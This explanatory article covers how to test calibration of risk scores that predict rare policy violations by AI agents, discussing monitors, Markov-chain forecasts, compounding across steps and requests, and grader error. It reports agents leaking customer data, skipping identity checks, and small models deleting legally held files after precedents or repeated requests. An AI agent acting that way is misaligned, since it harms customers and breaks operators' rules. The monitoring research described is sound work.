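# Testing whether risk scores for AI agents predict rare policy violations

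## What a risk score claims and what calibration means

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by taking actions, such as searching files, running code, sending messages, and making bookings and payments. A policy violation is an action that breaks a written rule set by the agent's developer or operator, as judged by a stated labelling procedure. A session is one run of an agent on one task, from the request to the last action.

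Developers and operators don't have time to read every session closely, so they score agents and their actions. A risk score is a number, produced before anyone knows the outcome, that should rise with the chance of a violation. A trust score rises as the expected risk falls. People use these scores to decide whether to block a session, send it to a human reviewer, or let an agent with a good record work with less supervision. Whether those decisions are sensible depends on what the score means, and current scores mean quite different things.

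### Probabilities and indices

A risk score of 2% means that a session has a 2% chance of containing a violation. We can check this by collecting many sessions that scored 2% and seeing whether about 2 in 100 contain a violation. A single session isn't enough to tell. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) uses an explanation that the UK Met Office used to give for its rain forecasts. If the forecast was 80% and your garden stays dry, the forecast wasn't wrong, because 80% doesn't mean certainty. It would count against the forecasts if, over many days with an 80% forecast, it rained on far fewer or far more than 80% of them.

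An index from 0 to 100 offers nothing of the kind to check. Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAudit*, grade the complete record of an agent's run on ten aspects, each from 0 to 100, partly by fixed rules and partly with a language model as judge. Their Composite Trust Score is a weighted sum of the ten:

$$CTS = \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i S_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i = 1$$

By default, whether the user's instruction survived intact and whether the tools returned correct output each have a weight of 0.15, while security has a weight of 0.08. An agent that scored zero on security and full marks on everything else would therefore get 92 out of 100. To prevent this, the framework caps the total at 30 if security, faithfulness to tool output or execution integrity scores 29.9 or less.

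A score of 91 does not mean a 9% chance of a violation. In the framework's first trial, five models each attempted nine tasks once, and three of the runs scored 91. AgentAudit's behavioural labels class two of those runs as "unsafe compliance" and the third as "safe and correct". Five runs scored 30, but only two of them are labelled unsafe; in the other three, the agent had failed to understand the task. These numbers are tiny, and one of the labels is puzzling because it marks a model as complying with a malicious instruction on a trip-planning task that contained no attack. The trial therefore can't show that the index is bad at ranking, but it does show why reading a score as a frequency would be a mistake. Nag and colleagues write that the weights "remain to be calibrated empirically", using "calibrated" in the looser sense of "tuned".

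AgentAudit reads the record only after the agent has finished, so its output is a grade for that session, not a forecast. That grade could still serve as a forecast for the agent's later sessions.

A score between 0 and 1 isn't necessarily a probability. *STARS* (2026) scores the risk each time an agent invokes a skill, a packaged routine it can call. It rescales two raw risk signals, each between a low and a high quantile of its values on a validation set, and takes their weighted average. A score of 0.5 is a position on the resulting scale, and the method doesn't guarantee that half of the invocations with that score turn out harmful.

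An index can be tested as a probability once someone uses labelled sessions to fit a function that converts its values to violation rates. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) does this for agent failures with a two-parameter logistic curve, and warns that even the direction of the relationship can differ between domains.

### Which unit, and which event

A percentage also needs a unit, which can be an agent, a session or a single action. GPT-5's average Composite Trust Score of 80.6 describes the agent as a whole. It averages seven runs that scored 90 or above and two that scored 30, so no single run scored close to it. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* scores a session by combining the average risk of its actions with the average of the riskiest ones, and *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) also combines scores for single steps into one for the whole run. STARS scores one action.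 Changing the unit changes the number a great deal. A 0.1% chance of a violation per action becomes nearly 5% per session of fifty actions if the actions are independent, which they rarely are.

The event a score predicts is even easier to mix up. Much recent work on calibration for agents concerns the agent's confidence that it will complete, or has completed, its task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models at Princeton on two sets of tasks, GAIA (general assistance with web browsing and files) and τ-bench (simulated customer service). After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded, and compared the answers with the results.

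The Princeton researchers also measured violations, but separately. A language model read the records and looked for broken constraints, such as a skipped identity check or a refund of the wrong amount. Princeton's *Methodology* defines the compliance score as one minus the fraction of tasks with a violation. The work includes a forecast of success but only counts violations afterwards, so it does not check a forecast of violations against the violations that occurred.

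Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) develop the forecasting half further in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*. They compute 48 features from the probabilities that the language model assigned to its own words during a run. These features describe how confidence changes from step to step, how unstable it is within a step, and how the run began and ended. A logistic model turns the features into a probability. Zhang et al. require that, among runs with probability $c$, a share of about $c$ have the outcome $y = 1$. A risk score should meet the same requirement, but in their paper $y = 1$ means that the agent solved the task.

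An agent can complete a task but violate policy, for example by issuing a refund without checking who the customer is, and it can fail without violating policy by giving up. Low confidence in success may well go along with violations in some settings, but that has to be tested separately, even when the confidence score is extremely well calibrated for success.

### Calibration and discrimination

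In an invented example, an operator scores 10,000 sessions, and a careful review of all of them finds violations in 20. The base rate, the share of scored sessions with a violation, is 0.2%. Unlike a real score, this one takes only four values, to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Score (predicted chance of a violation) | Sessions | Violations predicted | Violations found | Rate found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
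| 0.05% | 7,000 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.04% |
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 4 | 4 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 800 | 8 | 5 | 0.63% |
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 8 | 4% |
| All sessions | 10,000 | 25.5 | 20 | 0.2% |

Calibration is agreement between the predicted probabilities and the frequencies that follow. Silva Filho and colleagues give the usual definition for an outcome with two values. Write $S$ for the score and $Y = 1$ for a violation; the score has calibration if, for every value $s$ that it takes,

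$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s) = s$$

About 1% of the sessions with a score of 1% should contain a violation. The two columns of counts in the table are close, with some overestimation at the top.

Discrimination is a score's ability to rank sessions with a violation above sessions without one. The usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen violating session has a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with a tie counting as half. Random scoring gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gets 1. The example has 20 × 9,980 = 199,600 such pairs, and the score puts 168,500 of them in the right order, counting ties as half, so the AUROC is 0.84.

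If every session is instead given the same 0.2% risk, the forecast is perfectly calibrated, because it predicts 20 violations and 20 occur. But its AUROC is 0.5, so it doesn't help an operator decide which sessions to review.

Multiplying the original score by ten changes its four values to 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 50%. The AUROC is still 0.84 because it depends only on the order of the sessions, which hasn't changed. But the predicted number of violations is now 255, and an operator who hires reviewers on that basis will hire far more than needed.

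Medicine has a well-documented case of a model that ranked patients well but got their risks wrong. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) compare two models that predict cardiovascular disease over ten years. Other researchers had tested both on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. NICE Framingham looked marginally better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771 for QRISK2-2011, but it overestimated the risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011.

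Calibration can also improve in agents with little change in ranking. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, Zhang and colleagues cut the expected calibration error (roughly, the average gap between stated and observed rates) from 0.656 for the agent's own stated confidence to 0.031. The AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.614 to 0.644. The agents may have been extremely overconfident, with most of the calibration gain coming from lowering all the scores without changing their order.

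Rabanser and colleagues found a similar pattern across generations of models. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination on GAIA did not, and it got worse in some of the newest. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the third-place agent has a calibration score of 0.80 (one minus the calibration error) and an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance. The eighth-place agent is less well calibrated, at 0.74, but discriminates much better, with an AUROC of 0.71. These figures all concern task success, but there is no obvious reason why scores for violations should behave better.

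Developers sometimes have to choose between better ranking and better calibration. *STARS* ranks its candidate settings mainly by how well they bring high-risk invocations to the top, and uses calibration error only to break ties. The settings that caught more high-risk cases within a fixed review budget could also have worse calibration. That tradeoff is reasonable for an operator who reviews the top 2% of sessions whatever their scores, but bad for one who wants to know how many violations to expect.

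### Four levels of calibration

"Agreement with the frequencies" can be a more or less strict requirement. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (2016), Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues set out four levels of calibration for medical risk models. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* explains that each stricter level implies the weaker ones.

Mean calibration requires only that the average prediction equal the overall event rate. The invented score predicts 25.5 violations and 20 occurred, so its average prediction is about 28% too high. This is a weak requirement because, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, a model can meet it by giving every patient the overall event rate. The constant forecast of 0.2% meets it in the same way.

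Weak calibration asks for the right intercept and slope. Convert each predicted probability to log-odds, call the result $L$, and fit a logistic regression of the outcomes on it:

$$\log \frac{P(Y=1)}{1 - P(Y=1)} = a + bL$$

The slope $b$ should be 1. If it is below 1, the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. If it is above 1, they are too close to the middle. The analyst then fixes the slope at 1 and refits only the intercept $a$, which should be 0. A negative intercept means the predictions overestimate risk overall. In the four-value example, the slope is 0.96 and the intercept is −0.25, so the spread is about right but the predicted odds are all somewhat too high. Multiplying them by about 0.78 would correct this.

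A risk score can have a perfect calibration intercept and slope and still give wrong predictions over parts of its range. This happened in a simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, in which the model ignored a curved effect of one predictor. The intercept and slope were perfect on the data used for fitting because the standard way of fitting a logistic model guarantees it. A slope of 1 is therefore informative only on sessions that weren't used to build the score.

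A score is moderately calibrated if, at each value of the score, the event rate equals that value. This is the definition given above and what most people mean by "calibration". The example matches exactly at 0.2%, where 4 of 2,000 sessions contain a violation. At 1%, the score predicts 8 violations, but 5 occurred. Van Calster and colleagues recommend moderate calibration as the realistic target. The constant forecast also meets it, because it has only one value to match, so even moderate calibration is not evidence that a score can distinguish riskier sessions from safer ones.

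Strong calibration requires the score to match the true violation rate for every combination of inputs that the model uses. Suppose that 500 of the 2,000 sessions with a score of 0.2% involve payments, and that all four violations occur in those 500. If that pattern is not due to chance, the score is right on average, but the violation rate is 0.8% for payment sessions and close to zero for the rest. The score would therefore understate the risk for an operator who handles mostly payments.

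Van Calster and colleagues call this level utopian, and their simulations support this. Their model had four inputs with three possible values each, which gives 81 combinations. They fitted a model of the correct form to 10,000 simulated patients and checked it on another 10,000, but the event rates for the 81 combinations still didn't match the predictions. They matched only when each step used 10 million patients. Half of those patients had the event, and a rarer event would require even more patients. An agent's session comes with a request in free text, a set of tools and a history, so hardly any two sessions share the same combination. An analyst can check a few subgroups instead, but even five types of task would leave only four violations each on average.

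The small number of violations limits precision, and the large number of sessions does little to help. When violations are rare, the random error in a violation rate, as a fraction of the rate itself, is roughly one over the square root of the number of violations. For 20 violations that is 22%, however many clean sessions there are. Comparisons between the score's four values are less precise still, because they rest on counts of 3, 4, 5 and 8 violations.

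Van Calster and colleagues advise at least 100 events and 100 non-events for estimating a calibration intercept and slope, and 200 of each for a flexible calibration curve. At the example's base rate, 200 violations would take about 100,000 labeled sessions. They based this advice on simulations with an event rate of 50%, and their 2019 paper says more research is needed on how the requirement changes with the event rate. The advice is therefore a rough guide at best for violations at a rate of 0.2%.

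## Choosing the violation, the horizon and the unit to be scored

Nobody can check a risk score until someone has defined four things: the event that counts as a violation, the period after scoring in which it counts (the horizon), whether the forecast is for an action, a session or an agent (the unit), and the sessions that the forecast covers (the population). For example, "this session has a 1% risk" doesn't specify the event or the horizon. It could mean the chance that the agent breaks any of the operator's rules, or only the rule against sending customer data outside the company. It could cover the next action, the next five actions or the rest of the session. The population matters because a score that is right for refund requests may be wrong for coding tasks.

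Suppose we take all customer-service sessions that start in November and score each one after the customer's first message. We could then test the claim that about 1 in 100 of the sessions that score 1% will include a refund without an identity check between that message and the end of the session.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) puts choices like these into a contract with eight fields, for monitors that read a language model's internal activations. The fields include the target, when scoring happens relative to the action, the unit on which an alarm takes up someone's time, and the independent data used to set the threshold. Changing a field changes what the test estimates, so a good result under one contract applies to another only under a further assumption.

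The score must also be final before the outcome is known. That happens automatically in live use, but it's easy to get wrong when testing on old logs, because the file contains the whole session. A feature such as the session's total length would reveal part of the outcome. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which predicts failing runs from partial records, uses the final length to define the labels but never as an input. Information about outcomes can also leak into the score if developers look at the test results, adjust the score and test again on the same sessions. Gao's procedure is to freeze the features, models and thresholds, use the test data once, and keep crashed runs instead of replacing them.

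The data should be split by time and by task. Splitting by time means building the score on sessions before some date and testing it on later ones. This matches how the operator will use the score and exposes it to changes in the prompts, tools and models. Splitting by task means putting all runs of a task on the same side. Otherwise a score can do well just by matching test runs to tasks that went badly in the training data. The training and test sets of public datasets sometimes overlap. In LASR, which Gao used to test predictions of whether a model will refuse a request, 207 of the 969 distinct requests in the official test set also occur in the training set. Checking the unseen requests separately showed no visible harm in that case, as the best monitor's AUROC was 0.943 on those requests and 0.935 on all of them.

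### Violations as the end of a Markov chain

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) forecast violations with an explicit horizon, using a method simple enough to follow by hand. They study sequences of steps that look harmless individually. For example, an agent reads customer records, saves some of them to a working file, and then emails a summary containing the raw data outside the company.

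The system tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert these into one of five states: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. Reading sensitive data is enough to put the agent in the mild state. Reading it and then making an irreversible network request, such as sending an email, is a violation. The agent can't leave the violated state, because the request can't be undone.

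They then treat the sequence of states as a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Estimating these probabilities is a matter of counting. *ProbGuard* (2025), an earlier system that also models agents as Markov chains, has an example with a household agent: of 184 transitions from the state "in the kitchen, stove off", 31 led to "stove on", which gives a probability of about 17%. Dhodapkar and Pishori counted 2,375 transitions in 285 recorded sessions, or traces, and got the following matrix, $P$:

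| From | to safe | to mild | to elevated | to critical | to violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent in the mild state can violate within two steps in three ways. It can violate at once (0.13), stay mild and then violate (0.74 × 0.13 = 0.096), or move to elevated and then violate (0.13 × 0.07 = 0.009). The total is about 0.235. Multiplying the matrix by itself does this sum for every starting state, and for $h$ steps the forecast is one entry of the matrix power:

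$$P(\text{violated within } h \text{ steps} \mid \text{now in state } i) = [P^h]_{i,\,\text{violated}}$$

An agent that enters the violated state stays there, so the entry covers violations at any point up to step $h$. Starting from the mild state, the rounded numbers above give a 45% probability of a violation within five steps, and Dhodapkar and Pishori report 46.3%.

As $h$ grows, this probability goes to 1 from every state, because the chain has no state for "finished the task". An agent in the critical state has a 93% chance of getting through each step without a violation, so its chance of lasting 10 steps is 48% and its chance of lasting 100 is 0.07%. Dhodapkar and Pishori emphasize this result, writing that every agent will eventually violate if left unsupervised. The real sessions lasted between 2 and 25 steps, and 171 of the 357 ended without a violation. The infinite-horizon probability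 is useless as a forecast because it assigns 100% to every session. It therefore can't rank sessions, and it is far too high for code debugging, where 2 of 67 sessions contained a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori accept that in practice the relevant number is the risk within the expected length of the task.

The missing end state also affects the five-step numbers. They assume the agent takes five more steps, so they can overstate the risk for an agent that will finish in two. Adding a second state that the agent can't leave, for completed tasks, would let the chain forecast the risk for the rest of the session.

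The event is also a problem, because the rules are based on which tools the agent called and how sensitive the files were, not on what it wrote in the email. An agent that removed all the personal details before sending would count as a violator, just like one that pasted them in. Dhodapkar and Pishori say that this may inflate the violation rate in communication tasks, which was 100 out of 100. Their score therefore predicts whether an agent sends something out after reading sensitive data. An operator whose rule is "do not disclose customer data" needs to predict a different event, and a score perfectly calibrated for the first event could be far too high for the second, even if the grader makes no mistakes.

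### An average that fits no group

The traces come from 40 tasks, ten in each of four categories, which Claude Sonnet carried out 5 to 10 times each in a simulated environment. The categories turned out to be extremely different:

| Category | Sessions | With a violation | Risk within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56% to 67%, depending on the state |
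| System administration | 90 | 4 | under 5% from any state |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | under 5% from any state |

The pooled figure of 46.3% from the mild state doesn't describe any of these, but it can still pass a test. Suppose that 100 sessions reach the mild state, 52 in communication tasks with a risk of 85% and 48 in technical tasks with a risk of 4%. We should expect about 46 violations, as the pooled score predicts, so the score would pass a test that compares it with the overall rate. But it is far too low for the communication sessions and more than ten times too high for the technical ones. It is also right on average only for this mix of tasks. If communication tasks made up 10% of the sessions instead of 52%, we should expect about 12 violations.

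Pooling the task categories reverses the order of the states. Over five steps, the pooled risk is 46.3% from the mild state but only 29.5% from the critical state, partly because the mild states came disproportionately from the communication tasks. Within each category, Dhodapkar and Pishori found that the risk rises with the severity of the state.

They therefore fit a separate chain for each category. This is sensible, but the two technical categories had only six violations between them, so "under 5%" is a rough estimate. The ten tasks within a category may also differ from one another, so an operator who wants to rely on a score for a particular kind of work has to check it on that kind of work.

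Their monitor looks up the current state in the chain for the task's category and raises a warning when the five-step risk passes a threshold. In a test on 72 traces, it caught 36 of the 38 with a violation (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps ahead. It wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 without one (11.8%). A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% and wrongly flagged 38.2%.

A much cruder rule might have matched these results. Flagging every data-handling and communication session at the start, without looking at anything the agent does, would catch 180 of the 186 violating sessions (96.8%) across all 357 traces and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 others (11.7%). Dhodapkar and Pishori kept the proportions of categories and violations about equal when they split the data, so the test set should contain roughly a fifth of each group. That comes to about 36 correct flags and 4 false ones,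 the same counts as the monitor's, so the monitor may be doing little more than recognising the type of task.

None of this tests calibration, because Dhodapkar and Pishori don't compare their probabilities with how often violations followed. For example, they could have taken every moment in the test traces when a communication agent was in the mild state and counted how often a violation followed within five steps. If the forecast of 85.1% is right, one should follow about 85% of the time. Several of these moments can come from the same session, so the uncertainty has to be calculated by session. The detection rate can't replace this check, because it depends only on whether each score crosses the threshold. When they replaced the chain with one that also uses the previous state, accuracy in predicting the next state rose from 75.3% to 81.6%, but the detection and false-alarm rates stayed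 exactly the same.

Two features of the data would limit a calibration test anyway. The data weren't split by task, so most test sessions are probably new runs of tasks in the chain's training data. The split was also stratified by outcome as well as category, so the test set has the same violation rate as the training set by construction, which makes it easier for the average prediction to come out right. That rate was 53%, so even perfect agreement between predicted and observed rates would be weak evidence about an agent that violates in 20 sessions out of 10,000.

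### How far ahead to look

The choice of horizon changes the base rate even when the sessions and the violations stay the same. *PrefixGuard* scores a run after every step, and labels the score at step $t$ as positive if the run fails and has at most $H$ steps left:

$$p^{H}_{i,t} = \mathbb{1}\,[\,\text{run } i \text{ fails and } T_i - t \le H\,]$$

Here $T_i$ is the length of the run. Take 100 runs of 20 steps each, one of which fails. With a horizon of three steps, 4 of the 2,000 labels are positive, or 0.2%. With no limit on the horizon, all 20 labels from the failed run are positive, and the base rate is 1%. A score that is right for one horizon is five times too high or too low for the other. The four positives include the label at the run's last step, when there is nothing left to forecast.

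Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, train their forecaster, Recast, only on turns before the failure. Their event is an unsafe reply by a language model in a long conversation, often one where a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. After each turn, Recast outputs a probability that the first unsafe reply will come exactly one turn later, exactly two turns later and so on up to $H$, plus a probability that it won't come within $H$ turns. The risk score is the sum over the horizon:

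$$R_t = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \pi_t(h)$$

In one conversation about car theft, the score jumped to 0.85 after the fifth turn. Most of that came from a 0.41 probability of an unsafe reply two turns ahead and a 0.42 probability of one three turns ahead. The unsafe reply came two turns later. This is a good format for a risk score because anyone with the logs can check each probability separately.

Lin and colleagues mostly report warnings, though. With a horizon of three turns, Recast warned before 88.3% of the failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, and raised a false alarm in 12.3% of the harmless conversations. They count any warning before the failure as a success, even if the failure is more than three turns away and the three-turn forecast was therefore wrong. This probably isn't rare. At a lower warning threshold the average lead was 3.32 turns, so if the horizon was still three, many of the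 warnings counted as successes came more than three turns before the failure.

Lin and colleagues also report log loss, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the actual outcome shrinks. It rose from 0.18 to 0.64 as the horizon went from one turn to five. They attribute this to the greater uncertainty of the distant future, which is surely part of the explanation, but the longer horizon also raises the number of possible outcomes from two to six. Spreading the probability evenly would give a log loss of 0.69 with two outcomes and 1.79 with six, so the rise doesn't show on its own that the longer forecast is worse.

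Like the Markov chain, Recast has no calibration curve, and its dataset is far from ordinary use. It contains 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless conversations, and the researchers wrote many of the harmless ones to resemble the harmful ones. Recast raised false alarms in 24.6% of harmless conversations about privacy and 2.4% of those about misinformation and hate. Lin and colleagues recommend calibrating separately for each category.

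Some forecasts can't be tested for calibration. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) train a guard model to summarize what the agent is likely to do next and then label the situation "safe", "unsafe" or "potential unsafe". One can test whether blocking on these labels prevents harm, and in their experiments it did. But no observed frequency could contradict "potential unsafe", because the label has no probability or deadline.

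### From steps to sessions

Reviewers usually work through sessions, while many monitors score steps. Suppose that a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps, and that its errors are independent. The chance that a harmless session of $n$ steps gets at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22.6% for five steps, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty. So a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per step can send 40% of harmless ten-step sessions to a reviewer. Lin and colleagues also found more false alarms in longer conversations, with a rate of 5.3% for those of up to three turns and 19.3% for those of eight or more, though long conversations may also be harder in other ways.

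Independence is a strong assumption. Without it, as Gao points out, we know only that the session rate lies between $p$ and $np$ (or 100%, if $np$ is larger). For ten steps at 5%, the range is 5% to 50%. The rate is 5% if every session with a false alarm has one at all ten steps, and 50% if no session has more than one. More data on single steps won't narrow this range, so false alarms have to be counted by session.

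The same limits apply to violations. Fifty actions with a 0.1% risk each give a session risk of nearly 5% if violations are independent, but the risk could be as low as 0.1% if they come in bursts. A score that is accurate for single actions can therefore give an inaccurate session risk when compounded.

Compounding over rules has the same weakness. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose that each of an organisation's policies should assign a violation probability to the agent's next action, given everything it has done so far. They combine the policies with

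$$v = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

If the risk score is 10% for each of two policies, the combined score is 19%, which is right if the two kinds of violation are independent. If the same actions break both policies, the true chance of a violation is 10%.

They score a whole task by the score at its last step, which is a questionable choice because the violation may come earlier. An agent could leak a file at step four and finish with a harmless summary at step nine, and the last action would get a low score unless the policies were written to keep track of the leak. Some of their example policies also return numbers that aren't probabilities. One divides the sensitivity of the data the agent has touched by the maximum sensitivity, so sending out data at level 3 of 5 would score 0.6, whether or not 60% of such actions break a rule. The paper is conceptual, without experiments, and lists the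 calibration of risk as an open problem. But its "risk budget" is meant to be an expected number of violating tasks, and it is one only if the scores are calibrated.

The highest score in a session can't be assumed to be the probability of a violation either, even if every score is correct when it is given. Suppose that every session starts with a 10% risk of a violation. Halfway through, half of the sessions turn out to be harmless and their risk drops to 0%, while the risk in the other half rises to 20%. If the scores match these risks, the highest score is 10% in the harmless sessions and 20% in the others. The highest scores average 15%, but only 10% of sessions have a violation. A session's highest score may still be useful for ranking, but an operator who wants to read it as a probability has to test it as a new score.

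### Asking again

Compounding can also fail when every attempt is independent. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies small language models that run on a user's device and decide whether to carry out requests from a larger model in the cloud, such as deleting old files. Deleting a file that is under a legal hold is a violation.

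The researchers compared pairs of ten-request queues that differed only in the third item. In one queue it was an ordinary item, and in the other it was one whose restriction had been lifted, so acting on it was correct. The seventh item was still restricted in both. The model Qwen3.5-4B wrongly acted on the seventh item in 2 of 192 runs after the ordinary item and in 58 of 192 after the item with the lifted restriction. All 13 models tested became less safe after such a precedent, although the effect was small for a few.

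This is already a problem for a score that ignores the session's history. In an equal mix of the two kinds of queue, a constant forecast of 15.6% would be correct on average but wrong for both kinds, because their real rates are 1% and 30%.

Tian and colleagues then tested what happens when the cloud model resends a refused request, each time in a fresh session. After a precedent, Qwen3.5-4B complied with 58 of 192 requests, or 30.2%. If ten requests were independent, that rate would give a $1 - 0.698^{10}$, or about 97%, chance of at least one success. When they ran the ten requests on new items, the model complied at least once for 44.8% of the items, and for 47.9% in a second measurement.

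The reason is that items differ. Imagine two restricted files. The model never deletes the first, and it deletes the second in 10% of attempts. The pooled rate is 5%, which compounds to 40.1% over ten requests. But the first file is still there after ten requests, and the second has a 65.1% chance of being gone, so the average is 32.6%. In a more extreme case, the model always deletes one file in twenty and never deletes the others. The pooled rate is again 5%, and so is the risk over ten requests, because asking again changes nothing. In general, take $m$ restricted items, and let $q_i$ be the chance that the model leaves item $i$ alone in one attempt, with an average of $\bar q$. The share of items that we expect to survive $N$ attempts is then

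$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i^{N} \;\ge\; \bar q^{\,N}$$

As Tian and colleagues note, this follows from Jensen's inequality. The curve $q^N$ bends upwards, so averaging over unequal items gives more than the curve's value at the average. More items survive than the pooled rate suggests, and compounding that rate overstates the risk. The gap was large in most of the models that Tian and colleagues measured, including these four:

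| Model, after a precedent | Rate per request | Compounded over ten requests | Measured over ten requests (two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5 | 52.9% | 99.9% | 74.7%, 76.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.2% | 97.3% | 44.8%, 47.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.4% | 93.1% | 49.8%, 48.3% |
| granite-4.2-8B | 14.1% | 78.0% | 28.1%, 29.3% |

The new items used in the measurements don't explain the gap. For Qwen3.5-4B, Tian and colleagues also estimated the ten-request risk item by item from the original runs and got 43.4%.

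The compounded figure does estimate the risk when the cloud model sends one request about each of ten different restricted items, provided that the requests are independent. "The risk over ten requests" therefore has two values for the same model, 97% and about 45%, so the definition of the unit has to specify whether the requests concern the same item.

An operator with rare violations can make the same mistake with customers. Suppose that 0.2% of sessions contain a violation and that each customer runs 500 sessions. An operator who compounds that rate would expect 63% of customers to experience at least one violation. But if all the violations come from 5% of customers, who have violations in 4% of their sessions, then almost all of those customers will experience one and nobody else will. The share of customers affected is then about 5%, although the overall rate per session is the same.

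## Finding out which sessions broke the policy

Once the event, horizon and unit are settled, a grader has to decide which finished sessions contain a violation. The grader can be a person, a fixed rule or a language model. A test compares the risk score with the grader's labels, so the grader's mistakes can look like mistakes in the score or hide real ones. When violations are rare, this happens even if the grader seems very accurate.

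A grader's sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean sessions that it does not flag. Suppose the invented operator, with 20 violations in 10,000 sessions, uses a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%. The grader flags 18 of the 20 violations and about 50 of the 9,980 clean sessions. Counting all 68 flags as violations gives a rate of 0.68%, more than three times the true rate of 0.2%, because only about 27% of the flagged sessions are real violations.

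Overall accuracy doesn't show the problem. This grader is right about 99.5% of sessions, but a grader that never flags anything would be right about 99.8%.

### Correcting the violation rate

Write $\theta$ for the true violation rate, $p$ for the apparent one, and $Se$ and $Sp$ for sensitivity and specificity. Flags come from violations that the grader catches and from clean sessions that it flags by mistake:

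$$p = \theta\, Se + (1-\theta)(1-Sp)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for language-model graders:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

In the example, this is (0.00679 + 0.995 − 1) / 0.895 = 0.00179 / 0.895, or 0.2%, which is the true rate. But the numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers, the apparent rate of 0.68% and the false-alarm rate of 0.5%. A tiny error in the assumed specificity therefore ruins the estimate:

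| Assumed specificity | Corrected violation rate |
|---|---|
| 99.7% | 0.42% |
| 99.6% | 0.31% |
| 99.5% (true value) | 0.20% |
| 99.4% | 0.09% |
| 99.3% | −0.02% |

Sensitivity matters much less. Assuming 80% instead of 90% only moves the estimate to 0.23%.

People would have to check about 5,000 clean sessions to measure the specificity with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. By then they would also have found about ten violations, and that count would give a better estimate of the violation rate than the corrected one. With too few checks, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to made-up film recommendations with a specificity based on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

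The correction also fails if the grader flags nothing, because the numerator is then zero or negative whatever the true violation rate is. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. Its automatic gate passed all 100 conversations in a test batch in which human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language-model judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. But the developers had connected the gate only to crashes and a few hard checks, so the notes had no effect on its verdict. An operator who sees a violation rate of zero should first check that the judge's findings can affect the result.

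### What false flags do to the score

A reliability diagram plots the observed violation rate against the predicted rate. The next table shows how our grader affects this diagram, using the four-value score from the first section and the expected number of flags.

| Score | Sessions | Real violations | Flags | Real rate | Rate according to the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 7,000 | 3 | 37.7 | 0.04% | 0.54% |
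| 0.2% | 2,000 | 4 | 13.6 | 0.2% | 0.68% |
| 1% | 800 | 5 | 8.5 | 0.63% | 1.06% |
| 5% | 200 | 8 | 8.2 | 4% | 4.1% |

The lowest score is about right, but it looks eleven times too low because false alarms are expected to keep every group's measured violation rate at or above 0.5%, however safe its sessions are. The score of 1% overestimates the real rate, but it looks almost perfect because the false flags happen to make up the difference. The false flags also fall at random, so no score can rank them. They lower the measured discrimination (AUROC) from 0.84 to 0.59, which might lead an operator to throw away a useful score.

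Correcting each group separately assumes that the grader's specificity is the same in all of them, which it probably isn't. Sessions that handle passwords or payments give a grader more to be suspicious about, and they're also likely to have higher risk scores.

### How accurate graders are

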